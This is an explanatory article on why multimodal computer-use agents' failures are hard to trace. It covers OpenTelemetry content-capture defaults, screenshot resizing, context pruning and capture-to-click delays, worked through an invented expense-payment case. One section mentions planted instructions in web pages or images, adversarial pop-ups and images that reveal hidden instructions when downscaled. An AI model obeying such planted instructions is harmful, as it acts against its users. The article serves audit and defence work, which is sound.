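# Tracing the failures of multimodal agents when the image or sound behind them was not recorded

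## What record would explain an action by an agent that sees and hears?

A multimodal agent is an AI model that takes a series of actions through software tools, based on images, video or audio as well as text. Some operate a computer from screenshots, using mouse clicks and keystrokes. Others hold telephone conversations or control machines from camera frames. These agents can send payments, change records and delete files, so when one makes a mistake, somebody usually has to find out why from whatever log the system kept. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), an early proposal for overseeing agents, defined activity logs as records of "certain inputs and outputs". Because the definition requires only "certain" inputs, a log that keeps all the text but no images meets it, even if the agent could have found the decisive fact only in an image.

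### One turn of the cycle

The model cannot take a screenshot or press a mouse button. The code around it, called the harness, does both. *CUA-Lite* (2026), a paper on a platform for computer-operating agents, describes the harness as turning each observation and the history into input for the model, parsing the output into actions and running the loop. An observation is what the agent receives from its surroundings at one step, such as a screenshot, a camera frame or a stretch of audio. The harness also decides which observations reach the model, according to *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design. This makes the harness the natural place for a log.

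Each turn begins with a capture. In *MyPCBench* (2026), a benchmark in which agents work on a full Linux desktop, the harness requests a screenshot of 1280 by 800 pixels from the desktop. The agent built on Anthropic's model Claude then shrinks the image to 1280 by 720. The capture code can log the original image, its size and the time, but the model provider receives only the smaller copy.

The harness then assembles the context, which is everything the model receives for one decision, including earlier messages and any earlier images the harness has not removed. Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, the developer documentation for letting Claude operate a desktop, puts a screenshot at roughly 1,000 to 1,800 tokens, the units providers use to measure and bill input. Because images take up so much space, many harnesses drop old items (pruning) or replace them with a summary (compaction). In *SEAM*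 (2026), a safety benchmark for computer-operating agents, the standard set-up gave the model its full text history but only the current screenshot and the two before it. The agent received the body text of emails and client records only through screenshots, so a complete copy of the text history would not include that text. The harness can log the assembled context just before sending it. The provider receives the same material, but Anthropic's documentation states that screenshots from a session stay in the customer's environment and that Anthropic does not store them there for the customer. Separate rules govern how long Anthropic keeps the requests themselves.

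The model call returns an action, such as a left click at a pair of coordinates. The provider and the harness can both log this reply, but it records only a request. OpenAI's guide to computer use warns developers that the status "completed" on such a reply means the model has finished generating the call, and that the application still has to carry it out. When the harness does so, it can log the coordinates it used, the time and the result. The result may contain little information, since Anthropic's documentation lets the application answer a click with just "OK". Anthropic's sample logging function records the action type, the parameters and the result. A new screenshot then shows the agent what the click did, and the loop repeats. An agent that listens follows the same loop with stretches of audio instead of screenshots.

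A trace is the structured record of one run, and a span is the entry in it for a single operation, such as a model call. A span can contain a screenshot, a reference (a pointer to an image stored elsewhere), or neither. For agents that run on the customer's machines, the developer largely decides whether screenshots are kept. OpenAI's sample code tells the model to keep them "in memory", while according to OpenAI's integration guide, screenshots a developer has saved on the host remain until the developer removes them. The retention period is how long a provider or user keeps data before deleting it.

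### An invented case: 7,400 instead of 1,400

In this invented case, a company lets an agent process expense claims in a web application. A manager tells it to approve an employee's claim for 1,400. The screen lists two claims from that employee, one for 7,400 and below it one for 1,400, each with its own approval button. As the harness captures the screen, a calendar reminder pops up and hides the first digit of both amounts. The agent clicks the upper button and the company pays 7,400. The agent's log holds two entries: "click (812, 440)" and "payment approved".

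Unlike the reader, an investigator who has only the log, the manager's instruction and the bank statement doesn't know about the reminder, and at least five explanations fit those records.

The model may have misread a digit that was in plain view. According to its documentation, Anthropic offers a zoom tool because small text can be illegible at a screenshot's default resolution. Or something may have obscured the screen, which is what happened in this case.

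Another possibility is that the description of the larger claim contained a planted instruction telling the agent to approve that claim first. Anthropic warns that instructions on web pages or inside images can override the user's instructions. Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, cite experiments in which agents clicked on adversarial pop-ups in most trials, although human users would recognise and ignore them.

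The screenshot may have been out of date when the agent clicked. If the application re-sorted the list between the capture and the click, the agent clicked a position that was correct in the screenshot but wrong on the current page. OpenAI's sample code checks the target's position again immediately before clicking, because the page may have changed after approval. Claude can also return several actions in one reply, such as a click, some typing and a new screenshot. When it does, it has chosen the typing based on a screenshot taken before the click.

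Finally, the click may have landed in the wrong place. *cua-speedrun* (2026), a benchmark of agents' speed, describes how harnesses that resize screenshots have to convert the model's coordinates to desktop pixels. Suppose the expenses harness shrinks an 800-pixel-high screen to 720 pixels, as the Claude agent in *MyPCBench* does. A point 440 pixels down the model's image is then 440 × 800/720, or about 489, pixels down the real screen. A harness that skipped the conversion would click 49 pixels too high, enough to hit the row above. The log does not record whether 440 is a position in the image or on the screen.

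| Explanation | What an investigator would need |
|---|---|
| Misread digit | The image the model received, with both amounts legible in it |
| Obscured screen | The same image, with the reminder over the amounts |
| Planted instruction | The same image, and any page text in the context |
| Stale screenshot | The times of capture and click, and the order of the list at the click |
| Wrong click position | The sizes of screen and image, and the coordinates before and after conversion |

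The answer matters because the remedies differ. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, sort causes into system factors (how developers built the agent), contextual factors (the conditions and inputs of one particular use) and cognitive errors (flaws in the agent's observation, understanding, decision or execution). A missing coordinate conversion is a system factor that can be fixed in the code. The reminder is a contextual factor. A misread digit is a cognitive error, and may call for a different model or a sharper image. Ezell and colleagues treat these as links in a causal chain, so several may apply at once, as when a number is half hidden and therefore easier to misread. They call for specific evidence to test each hypothesis, including activity logs and documentation of the system and its tools. Finding the component and the step that caused a failed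 run is called failure attribution, and the investigator of the 7,400 can hardly begin it with only two log entries.

### The action and what it rested on

Both entries in the expenses log accurately record what the agent did, but they leave out what it relied on. *GRADE* (Zhao, 2026) draws this distinction for agent traces in general, with the example of a booking agent that reads a price, reserves and then confirms. If the price changes in between, the run fails even though every step happened in the right order. Any trace gives the order of the steps, but it takes extra work to obtain an action's lineage, which is the set of links back to the observations it depended on.

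Zhao grades such links by the evidence for them. A link is observed when the trace shows the access, for example when a step edits a named file. It is declared when the developer has added logging that records reads and writes. Otherwise an analyst has to infer it under an assumption, the weakest being that each step used everything before it. Even an observed link shows only that two steps accessed the same resource, not that one relied on the other. In one set of tool-using runs, Zhao had to connect each consequential database write to every earlier read because the traces did not show which read the write had used.

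When an agent works from a screen, the claim that a click was based on the latest screenshot is an unreliable inference. An agent set up as in *SEAM* has three screenshots and its own earlier replies in its context, and any of these could have supplied the wrong amount.

Zhao's measurements give some reason to be cautious about how much lineage can help. Adding dependency data to simple counts of steps and tool calls improved failure prediction on three of six datasets. But a preregistered test could not distinguish the real links from fake ones, which joined each step to the same number of earlier steps but not the same steps. That result concerns predicting failures from the overall shape of a run. Someone investigating a single payment needs the content of one observation, and the shape of the graph does not help much with that.

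### Five conditions for an audit

Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) ask in *Auditable Agents* what an auditor needs to reach a defensible verdict on an agent's past action. In their account, such a verdict names the action, its context, whether it complied with a stated policy, who or what was responsible, and what protects the record from alteration. Each part requires one dimension of auditability.

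Action recoverability measures how well a record shows what happened, and it has two parts. Coverage is the fraction of relevant actions that appear in the record, and fidelity is the average fraction of necessary fields that survive for those actions. The expenses log covers the approval but gives neither the amount nor the claim, so its fidelity is low. Nian and colleagues count a field as necessary if an auditor needs it to reconstruct the action's outward effect. A log with the amount, the payee and the button would therefore score perfectly without any screenshots, but the investigator would still not know why an agent working from images chose that button.

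Lifecycle coverage concerns the phases around the action, such as retries, blocked attempts and human approvals. The expenses log has no entry for a manager's confirmation. The agent may never have asked for one, or nobody may have recorded the answer. Nian and colleagues concede that their measure alone cannot distinguish between these cases.

Policy checkability means that the record contains enough to decide whether the agent complied. Responsibility attribution traces the chain from whatever carried out the action back to the person who started the task. In the expenses case, the chain is short (manager, agent, application), but it does not identify the fault, because it would be the same whether the model misread a digit or the harness clicked 49 pixels too high.

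Evidence integrity, which the other four depend on, has levels. At the bottom level, anyone with access can change an entry unnoticed. At the next, an append-only log prevents deletion and reordering. The third level uses hashes, which are short values computed from a file or entry. A hash shows whether a copy is identical to the original, but no one can reconstruct the original from it. In a hash chain, each entry contains the hash of the one before, so a later change to any entry breaks the links after it. At the top level, digital signatures let an outsider verify the record without trusting the system that produced it. None of these levels adds content to the record. If the company signed its two-line log, the investigator could be sure that the agent clicked at (812, 440) but would know no more about why.

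Nian and colleagues support the framework with a formal result, Proposition 1. If a field needed to apply a machine-checkable rule is missing from every log entry that could bear on that rule, then whether the rule was followed is undecidable, however many events the log contains. The proof takes a few lines and rests on the fact that a decision requires the relevant entries, taken together, to include every needed field.

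Suppose one rule allows the agent to approve only the amount in its instruction. The agent's log omits the amount, but the payment system shows 7,400 and the instruction was for 1,400, so an auditor who adds both to the record can establish a violation. Suppose a second rule forbids the agent from approving a claim while another window covers the amount. Checking that rule requires the layout of the screen at the moment of capture, which no entry contains. It would still be impossible to check if the company had logged every mouse movement and network request that day. The investigator can therefore prove that the agent paid the wrong sum but cannot check the one rule that bears on the cause.

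Nian and colleagues call the proposition "not a deep result", and it follows almost directly from their strict definition of "decidable". Under a rule that payments above 5,000 need approval, a payment of 1,400 complies whatever the approval field contains, yet a log without that field counts as undecidable. The result also covers only rules that a machine can check, so it does not cover the question "why did the agent approve 7,400?" All five explanations for that approval produce the same two log entries, so the entries cannot be used to tell which is correct, though an investigator might guess from experience which fault is the most common. Nian and colleagues also do not formally prove that five dimensions are enough, and they name embodied agents, which act physically in the world, as a case that may require more.

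### Why text can often be fetched again and a screen cannot

An investigator can often make up for a text-based agent's sparse log. Any file the agent read is probably still there, and the investigator can rerun any command it ran. Shah and Kathrotia similarly note that a harness can safely replace old command output with a placeholder because it can retrieve the original later, but it cannot re-fetch a screenshot of a changing interface. The difference is one of degree, since people edit files and the price in Zhao's booking example was text. But many text sources keep old versions, and any copy of a passage has the same content.

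For a few seconds, the screen in the expenses case showed a particular combination of the list of claims, its sort order, the arrangement of the windows and the reminder on top. The company's database can return both claims the next morning, but not the position of a pop-up. Nian and colleagues state more generally that no later analysis can recover a field that is missing from every entry and left no trace in the surviving material. Sometimes a trace does survive. For example, the calendar server may show that a reminder was due at that minute, which would make the obscured-screen explanation more likely without showing which digits the reminder hid.

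Replay, or running the agent again from recorded inputs to see whether the failure recurs, has the same problem. According to OpenAI's guide, the environment's state is separate from the conversation with the model, and continuing the conversation does not restore a browser session or a login. An investigator who reopens the claims page and restarts the agent is testing it on a different picture, probably one without a reminder. A correct approval on the second attempt would therefore reveal little about the first.

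Speech leaves even less evidence, because a spoken sentence survives only in whatever recording the harness made. The caller can repeat it, but the background noise and pace will be different, and by then the caller knows what went wrong. If a caller said "fourteen hundred" and the agent paid 7,400, the repetition cannot show what reached the microphone the first time.

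## Why do standard tracing tools leave images and audio out?

The company in the expenses case may never have decided to leave screenshots out of its log. Many developers add a ready-made tracing library to the harness, and unless they change its settings, the defaults determine what the trace contains. These libraries are often based on OpenTelemetry, an open standard for collecting traces and other operating data from software of all kinds. Its conventions for generative AI define the names and meanings of the fields in a span, so that one company's tool can read a trace written by another's.

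### What a default trace contains

OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* gives each field a requirement level. A span for a model call must include the operation and the provider, and it should include the number of tokens. The messages to the model, including any images, are "Opt-In", as are the model's reply and the arguments and results of tools. The library leaves out opt-in fields unless the developer enables them.

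| Operation | Default fields | Opt-in fields |
|---|---|---|
| Model call | Provider, model, token counts, reason the reply ended, identifier of the reply | Standing instructions, messages and images sent, the reply itself |
| Tool call | Name and type of the tool, identifier of the call | Arguments (such as click coordinates), result (such as a screenshot) |

When an agent operates a computer, a click is typically a tool call with its coordinates as an argument, and default traces omit tool arguments. A default trace of the expenses run would therefore contain even less than the company's two-line log. It would show that the model requested a tool and that the tool ran without an error, but not that the agent clicked at (812, 440). OpenTelemetry's *LLM call examples* include a similar case, in which a user asks about the weather in Paris. With capture off, the first spans show 47 input tokens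 and a call to a tool named "get_weather", but neither the city nor the forecast.

The default fields offer small clues. Since screenshots use so many tokens, a jump in the input token count suggests that the harness sent one. Version 1.3b0 of OpenTelemetry's Python helper library can record separate token counts for text, images and audio (OpenTelemetry, 2026), which would make that inference safer. But the count doesn't show what was in the image, because an image generally uses the same number of tokens with or without a calendar reminder on it. The reply's identifier might help the provider find the original request, if the provider still has it.

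### Why OpenTelemetry chose this default

Greptime (2026), a database company, traces the conventions to a working group that started in April 2024. The group first aimed to standardize the fields recorded for model calls, such as the model's name, token usage and response time. Engineers need these fields to keep a service fast and affordable, and can record them without recording the content of messages. An early version, OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI operations*, allowed libraries to capture prompts and replies but required a way to turn this off. The first reason it listed for this requirement was privacy, since users may enter sensitive information.

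Under the later text, libraries should not capture content by default but should let developers opt in. OpenTelemetry gives three reasons: storage costs, regulation, and the need for different access rules for operational data and user data. Access is a particular concern with screenshots. An engineer has to open a service's traces to find out why it is slow. If each trace includes a picture of the expenses screen, the engineer also sees colleagues' names, their claims and whatever else was open on the desktop.

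Developers have three options. The default is to record no instructions, inputs or outputs. Developers can instead record the content on the span itself. OpenTelemetry considers this suitable when the volume is manageable and the storage either complies with privacy rules or isn't subject to them, as in testing before release. They can also store the content elsewhere and put only a reference on the span. OpenTelemetry recommends this for production systems with large volumes or sensitive data, because the external store can have its own access rules.

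An agent that handles real expense claims fits that last description, but external storage is the least finished of the patterns. In April 2026 OpenTelemetry's page still contained the line "TODO: document a common approach to record references to externally stored content." A contributor, michaelsafyan, had earlier proposed adding "reference attributes" to the specification, but the proposal was still a draft in January 2025. Without a shared format, one company's viewer may not recognise another company's references as links to images.

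OpenTelemetry has since moved the conventions to a separate repository. The old list of fields, *Gen AI*, now marks each entry as moved but keeps the warning that input messages probably contain sensitive data. Version 1.3b0 of OpenTelemetry's Python library, released in October 2026, still captures no message content unless the developer changes a setting. TrueFoundry, a vendor of AI infrastructure, describes content capture under the current conventions as "an opt-in policy decision". This documentation shows the libraries' default behavior but gives no figures on how many developers opt in, so companies may keep a good deal more.

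### How the format represents images and audio

A message in the OpenTelemetry format consists of parts, and OpenTelemetry's examples list three that can contain or point to media. A "blob" contains the data itself, a "uri" contains a web or storage address, and a "file" contains the identifier of a file uploaded earlier, for instance to the model provider. Each can also include the type of media (image, audio or video) and the exact format, such as PNG or WAV. Microsoft's .NET libraries define the same parts in the source file *OtelMessageParts.cs*.

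A blob stores the image in the trace itself, whereas an address or identifier is useful only while the file it points to still exists unchanged. In *GenAI Util*, OpenTelemetry's documentation for the Python library, the "uri" part has fields for the kind of content, the format and the address, but none for a hash. An investigator who follows the address a month later therefore can't use that part to check whether the file has changed. The part also lacks a field for the time of capture, which an investigator would need to test the stale-screenshot explanation.

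Screenshots can also be missed, because a harness often returns them to the model as the result of a tool call, and the Python library defines the content of a tool result as "Any". A tracing library could therefore leave the image in whatever form the model provider uses, and a viewer that looks only for the three media parts would miss it.

### What happens to an image once capture is on

Traces usually consist of text, so the tracing library has to turn an image's bytes into characters. The standard method, base64, splits every three bytes into four groups of six bits and writes each group as one of 64 characters. An image of *n* bytes therefore becomes 4 × ⌈*n*/3⌉ characters, an increase of about one third. For example, a 600,000-byte screenshot would become 800,000 characters.

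Anyone with the complete encoded string can recover the exact image from it, but if the viewer doesn't decode the string, the investigator sees only very long text. *See What Your AI Sees*, an announcement from the maintainers of the open-source tracing tool MLflow, gives the example "iVBORw0KGgo", which is how an encoded PNG image begins.

Repeating the images adds far more data than encoding them. Each model call has its own span, whose input messages field contains the whole chat history the model received. Suppose an agent takes a new screenshot before each of 50 calls. If the harness never removes old images, the first span contains one, the second two and the last 50, which makes 1 + 2 + … + 50 = 1,275 copies. At 800,000 characters each, they take up about 1.02 gigabytes, although the 50 original files total only 30 megabytes. With at most three screenshots in the context, as in *SEAM*,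 the same run produces 147 copies and about 118 megabytes. Storing each image once and referring to it from the spans avoids nearly all of this growth.

A tracing product may limit the size of a single field or a whole batch of data, and OpenTelemetry warns that even plain text can exceed such limits. If the product discards an oversized field, the span looks as though the developer never turned capture on. If it rejects the whole span, the model call disappears from the trace.

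A product may also cut the field to the permitted length. OpenTelemetry requires messages to appear in the order the harness sent them to the model, so simply cutting off the end removes the newest messages first. The screenshot from just before the click would be among the first items removed. The cut can also remove closing brackets, leaving text that software cannot parse.

OpenTelemetry allows a more careful form of truncation, in which the library shortens individual messages and preserves the structure around them. This can work well for text, but it leaves little of an image. If the library keeps the first 10,000 of the screenshot's 800,000 characters, they decode to 7,500 bytes, or 1.25% of the file. A PNG file stores its width and height near the beginning, so the investigator could still use the image size to check the coordinate conversion. But the picture data normally runs from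 top to bottom, so at best the investigator would recover a thin strip along the top edge, which would miss the amounts in the expenses case because they were near the middle of the screen.

Sampling can remove the whole run. To limit costs, tracing systems often keep only a fraction of traces, and some decide which to keep at the start of a span. OpenTelemetry lists fields that can matter for this decision, such as the operation, provider, model and server address, but none of them indicates that a payment is about to go wrong. If the system keeps one run in ten at random, the investigator has a 90% chance of finding no trace of the faulty payment. Other systems wait until a run has ended and keep the ones with errors, but the payment of 7,400 went through without a technical error, so it would look like a success.

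In OpenTelemetry, a library can support an upload hook, code that sends content to a store the developer chooses. The library should run this hook whether or not the span is sampled, so an investigator may find a stored screenshot that no surviving span refers to.

A trace can also point to a file that never arrived, if the hook writes its reference before the upload is lost. According to OpenTelemetry, the upload queue in the Python library holds 20 uploads by default, and the library drops new ones when the queue is full. If the hook itself fails, the library logs the error and carries on, so that a fault in the tracing cannot crash the application. That is sensible for most services, but it means an agent's images can go unrecorded while the agent keeps working normally.

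A reference that worked at first can also fail later, because the address expires, somebody deletes the file, or a new file replaces it under the same name. One of the image addresses in OpenTelemetry's examples leads to a logo on the main branch of a code repository, so it returns whichever version is current. That is harmless for a logo, but if a harness saved every screenshot as "latest.png" and logged that address, each step in the trace would lead to the final screenshot. This is worse than a dead link, because an investigator could mistake the screen after a payment for the screen before it.

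Naming files by their hash prevents this. In version 0.2b0 of its Python library, OpenTelemetry began to name uploaded system instructions (the standing instructions to the model) by their SHA-256 hash and to check whether a file already exists before uploading it again. Changed instructions get a new name, so an old reference does not accidentally lead to new text. An investigator can also recompute the hash and compare it with the name. The release notes mention only system instructions, but the method would work equally well for screenshots. Two screenshots that differ only in the clock would still need separate files.

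### How tracing products store media

MLflow avoids much of the size problem by taking media out of the trace. Since version 3.11, according to MLflow, its automatic logging looks for binary content in eight patterns, including the image formats of Anthropic, Amazon Bedrock and Google Gemini, and the audio that OpenAI's models receive or return. MLflow moves the bytes to its artifact store, the file storage it already uses for models, and leaves a reference in the span. The interface uses that reference to display the image or play the audio when somebody opens the trace. By MLflow's figures, a single generated image takes up about 1.8 megabytes as base64, or roughly 1.35 megabytes of image data, and none of that has to stay in the database used for trace searches.

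In the expenses case, this would have preserved the screenshot with the reminder on it, provided the harness sent the image through a supported library in one of the eight patterns. For other content, the developer has to create an attachment in code. If a harness gives the model an ordinary web address instead of the image data, the span contains no image bytes to extract, and the investigator again depends on the link. MLflow's advertised claim that it shows media "exactly as your model saw it" is also too strong, because a provider can still resize an image after receiving it.

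Google Cloud's *Collect and view multimodal prompts and responses* explains how to use OpenTelemetry's upload hook with agents built with Google's Agent Development Kit or the LangGraph framework. The developer switches on the hook and chooses a storage location. The library then writes the inputs, outputs and system instructions to files there, and adds a log entry with labels such as "gen_ai.input.messages_ref" that point to the files. Google Cloud advises developers to keep the files for as long as the log, which lasts 30 days by default. If the two periods differ, the investigator may find log entries that point to deleted files, or files whose log entries are gone.

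A viewer without permission to read the stored files gets an error message instead of the image. OpenTelemetry intended this separation of access, but an investigator has to get permission before the files expire. The stored input may also contain only a link to an image. The investigator then has to follow one link from the log entry to the stored file and another from the file to the image, and either step can fail.

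Other products handle images and audio differently. An analytics plugin for the same development kit moves them to cloud storage and, according to Google, keeps a reference called "ObjectRef" in a database. Braintrust, a company that sells tracing tools, uploads image inputs as attachments for certain Gemini requests. Some software does not follow the default of recording nothing. LiteLLM's *OpenTelemetry v1* describes a gateway, used by applications to reach different models, that has put the request and the response on a span by default since version 1.81.0. An investigator therefore cannot tell from a company's use of OpenTelemetry alone whether any images exist, because that depends on the product, its version and its settings on the day of the failure.

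### Is recording nothing a sensible default?

The developers of a general-purpose tracing library cannot know what will appear in the messages, because the library serves chatbots and search tools as well as agents. Someone who installs it to measure response times may not realise that it could copy medical letters or salaries into a system that the whole engineering department can read. If capture is off by default, a company has to choose to collect such data and can arrange storage and access first. The argument is stronger for screenshots, because software can find and remove a card number more easily in text than in a picture.

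OpenObserve, which sells tracing software and so has an interest in the matter, argues instead for recording content. An engineer can usually fix a slow database query without reading the data in it, but usually has to read the prompt and the reply to find out why a model gave a bad answer. The argument is stronger for an agent that works from a screen, because nobody can capture the same screen again afterwards, and a company that turns on capture after a failure will only have a record of later ones.

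OpenTelemetry's reasons apply most strongly to putting images on spans. They apply less to external storage, where a company can restrict access and store images more cheaply, although privacy law still applies to them. A developer whose agent makes payments based on what is on a screen therefore has good reason to override the default before the first run. The library can hardly do this alone, because somebody has to decide where the images go and who may open them. OpenTelemetry's upload hook requires the developer to specify a storage location.

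## Is the image in the log the one the model saw?

Even if the developer keeps a screenshot for every step, the one from just before a faulty click may mislead an investigator. It may be sharper than the copy the model received. The harness may have removed it from the context before the click, or the screen may have changed between the capture and the click. A hash detects none of these problems, because nobody has altered the file.

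### Resizing

According to Anthropic's *Coordinates and bounding boxes*, a guide to how Claude handles positions in images, every image must meet two limits. On Anthropic's standard tier, neither side may exceed 1,568 pixels, and the image may use at most 1,568 visual tokens. Each token covers a patch of 28 by 28 pixels, so an image needs ⌈width/28⌉ × ⌈height/28⌉ tokens.

A full-HD screenshot of 1920 by 1080 pixels needs 69 × 39 = 2,691 tokens. At 1568 by 882, it would meet the first limit but still need 56 × 32 = 1,792 tokens. Anthropic's software therefore shrinks it to 1456 by 819, which needs 52 × 30 = 1,560. The width is already a multiple of 28, so the software then pads only the height, adding empty space to reach the next multiple, 840 pixels.

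The smaller copy has 1,192,464 pixels, about 57.5% of the original's 2,073,600. A digit 12 pixels tall in the original is about 9 pixels tall in the copy (12 × 819/1080). An investigator who reads a 7 easily in the original may conclude that the model misread a clear digit, when the digit the model received was less clear.

These figures apply to older models that are still in use, such as Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. According to Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 and later models accept up to 2,576 pixels on the long side and 4,784 tokens, so a full-HD screenshot fits without resizing. By the same formula, a 4K screenshot of 3840 by 2160 pixels shrinks to 2576 by 1449, which leaves 45% of the pixels.

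The point at which screenshots are shrunk has changed too. Anthropic's *Best practices for computer and browser use with Claude* (2026) warns that the API, which receives the harness's requests, silently shrinks oversized screenshots. When it does, even a log of the exact bytes the harness sent holds a larger image than the model processed. Anthropic's current computer-use tools reject oversized screenshots instead, so the harness has to shrink them first. The harness then sends an image of the right size, but a log written by the capture code may still contain the original.

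Harnesses that shrink images themselves don't all use the same size. The best-practices guide suggests starting with 1280 by 720 for the older models. It also offers a formula based on a limit of 1.15 million pixels, which gives slightly smaller dimensions than the token limit does.

| Treatment of a 1920 × 1080 screenshot | Size the model receives | Pixels left | Height of a 12-pixel digit |
|---|---|---|---|
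| Older model, shrunk to the token limit | 1456 × 819 | 57.5% | 9.1 |
| Older model, shrunk with the 1.15-million formula | 1429 × 804 | 55.4% | 8.9 |
| Older model, shrunk to the suggested starting size | 1280 × 720 | 44.4% | 8.0 |
| Opus 4.7 or later, sent at full size | 1920 × 1080 | 100% | 12 |

An investigator who knows only that the agent ran on an older model cannot tell which of these sizes applied. The size also affects where a reconstructed click falls on the screen. A point 700 pixels down the image is 923 pixels down the screen if the image was 819 pixels high, but 940 pixels down if it was 804 pixels high.

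Some products make this choice for the user. Anthropic's *Let Claude use your computer from the CLI* explains that the coding agent Claude Code shrinks every screenshot and has no setting for the target size. On one laptop it reduces 3456 by 2234 pixels to about 1372 by 887, roughly 16% of the original pixels. Text loses less detail than that percentage suggests, because high-density displays like this one draw each letter with about twice as many pixels in each direction as standard displays do.

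Claude Code also leaves its own terminal window out of the screenshots, though the user can still see it. A separate recording of the screen would therefore show a window that was missing from the model's images. A browser harness can have a similar gap. According to Anthropic, some dropdown menus belong to the operating system and do not appear in a capture of the web page, so the model may not see an open menu that is visible to the user.

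Compression can remove further detail if the harness logs an exact PNG but sends the model a smaller JPEG. The zoom tool instead gives the model more detail by showing it part of the screen at full resolution. If the log keeps only the full screenshots, the investigator may be unable to read a digit that the model received clearly. The harness captures the zoomed region separately, so the zoomed image may also show a later state of the screen than the logged screenshot.

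Researchers have shown that an image can look harmless at full size but contain instructions once software shrinks it. An investigator who examines only the original could therefore wrongly rule out a planted instruction.

### Pruning

An image that reached the model intact may still be missing from the log by the end of the run. In the simplest form of pruning, the harness keeps the newest few screenshots and replaces each older one with a text placeholder. Anthropic's example placeholder is "[Image omitted]", and its sample code writes the placeholder directly into the list of messages that the harness sends to the model.

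Anthropic's simplified agent loop returns this list when the task is finished. The list contains the user's instruction and all the model's replies and actions, so a developer could easily save it as the log, but it includes only the images that the harness had not yet replaced.

In a 20-step run with one new screenshot per step and a buffer of three, the context at the sixth model call contains screenshots 4, 5 and 6. The harness replaces screenshot 4 with a placeholder before call 7, screenshot 5 before call 8 and screenshot 6 before call 9. At call 20, the context contains 17 placeholders and screenshots 18, 19 and 20.

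If the faulty click came from call 6, the saved list no longer contains any of the three images the model saw. The click now follows six placeholders, so the model wrongly appears to have acted without any image. The placeholders have no date or step number, so the investigator cannot tell from them that screenshot 3 had been removed by call 6 but screenshot 4 had not. A harness that saved its messages before every call would have kept all 20 images.

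Anthropic's recommended defaults prune less often to reduce cost. With prompt caching, the provider charges about a tenth of the normal price for the opening part of a request that is unchanged from the previous one. Removing one screenshot each turn would keep changing that part, so Anthropic suggests keeping the last three screenshots and pruning in batches of 25. Nothing is then removed until the 29th screenshot. A 20-step run would end with all its images in the list, but a 60-step run would end with only 10 of its 60.

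These settings are still not enough to work out which images the model had, because the guide's text and the sample code differ on which ones to replace. Under the text, the harness would replace the oldest 25 images and leave screenshots 26 to 29. The code sets aside the newest three and then replaces the last 25 of the other 26, which leaves screenshots 1 and 27 to 29.

The number of images in a request can also affect their size. Once a request contains more than 20 images, Anthropic limits each side of every image to 2,000 pixels. On a newer model, a screenshot 2,500 pixels wide is acceptable at step 5 but too large when the request reaches 21 images. The harness then has to shrink or remove the screenshot. If the harness shrinks it, the model receives two versions of the same screenshot during one run.

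With Anthropic's newest models, including Claude Opus 5.5, a saved message list can have the opposite problem and contain images that the model no longer received. Anthropic advises developers not to prune old screenshots themselves for these models, because removing an early one invalidates later records of the model's reasoning that the harness passes back. It recommends letting its servers clear old screenshots from the context instead, which may leave them in the local list.

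Anthropic describes the same mismatch for compaction on its servers, which leaves the full history in the harness's own list. The response shows that compaction occurred and where the retained messages begin. Anthropic advises deleting everything before that point from the list to save tokens. A developer who does this without first saving a copy loses the early screenshots.

Some agents avoid the problem by storing frames separately from the model's context. Shah and Kathrotia describe a design that keeps every frame on disk and puts a limited selection back into the prompt. This improved task success compared with keeping text summaries alone, so the design is useful for more than auditing. But a complete folder of frames does not show which ones the model had when it chose a particular click.

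### The gap between capture and click

Even when a log holds the exact image the model received, the screen may have changed by the time the agent clicks. *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents* (2026) measured an average of 6.51 seconds between observation and action on ten tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary desktop work. On Android phones, *Mind the Gap* (2026) measured gaps of 4.18 to 15.43 seconds, using three multi-step tasks per agent and ten trials. These samples are small, but in both settings the gap is long enough for a page to finish loading or a list to reorder.

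It is harder to establish how often such a change affects an action. An action is stale if it fitted the screenshot but no longer fits the screen when the harness carries it out. In *Don't Sleep, Keep Watch*, Su, Shao and colleagues (2026) ran two unmodified agents on 100 OSWorld tasks, three times each. Based on changes in the screen, they classed 17.4% of one agent's steps and 17.2% of the other's as stale.

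Many of those changes were probably harmless. Su and colleagues also tested NightWatch, a small model that watches the screen continuously and can interrupt the agent. It cut the first agent's stale steps to 8.3%, but task success rose only from 66.3% to 68.0%, which is less than the variation between runs. NightWatch cancelled only 0.03 actions per task because they had lost their target, although it may have missed some. An investigator should therefore check for a stale screenshot, but finding one does not prove that it caused the failure.

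The harness can also take screenshots too early. Su and colleagues found that in 9.6% of one agent's steps and 11.4% of the other's, the harness captured the screen before the screen had finished updating after the previous action. The official OSWorld scripts wait from 0 to 10 seconds after an action. If the wait is too short, the log shows a half-loaded page. The model did receive that image, but an investigator might mistake the half-loaded page for a fault in the application.

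*One Step, Four Clocks* (Chen and Wang, 2026) gives the clearest example of an accurate log that points to the wrong conclusion. In one of its tasks, an agent has to click a balloon that drifts across the screen. In the illustrated run, the agent correctly located the balloon in its screenshot, but the balloon moved before the click arrived, and the click missed by 84 pixels. If an investigator drew that click on the saved screenshot, it would appear on the balloon.

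When Chen and Wang froze the screen while the agent was deciding, it succeeded in every trial. With the balloon moving at 8 pixels per second, it failed in every trial, although its clicks met the deadline. They then kept the model call and all the timings the same but took the click position from the newest screenshot instead of the first, and success rose from 0% to 100%. They designed the tasks to change during the agent's response, so these percentages demonstrate the mechanism but don't measure how common it is in ordinary work.

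The balloon also shows a weakness of replay. If an investigator gives the saved screenshot to the same model again, the model will probably choose the same position, which is correct for that image. The replay would suggest that nothing was wrong with the agent, because it leaves out the movement that caused the miss.

Chen and Wang separate four moments in a response: when the screen changes, when an observation arrives, when the decision becomes final, and when the action reaches the application. Depending on their order, the agent may miss an event, act on an old observation when a newer one is available, make a correct decision that a later change invalidates, or act too late.

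Capture and click times alone are not enough to tell these failures apart. In two runs of another task, the agent had to click a notification before it disappeared. Both clicks reached the application 400 milliseconds after the observation, and both failed. In the first run, the notification disappeared after the decision was final. In the second, it disappeared before the decision was final, but the latest screenshot still showed it. Delivering the click faster might have saved the first run, while the second needed a more recent screenshot. To distinguish the two runs, Chen and Wang also needed to know when the notification disappeared.

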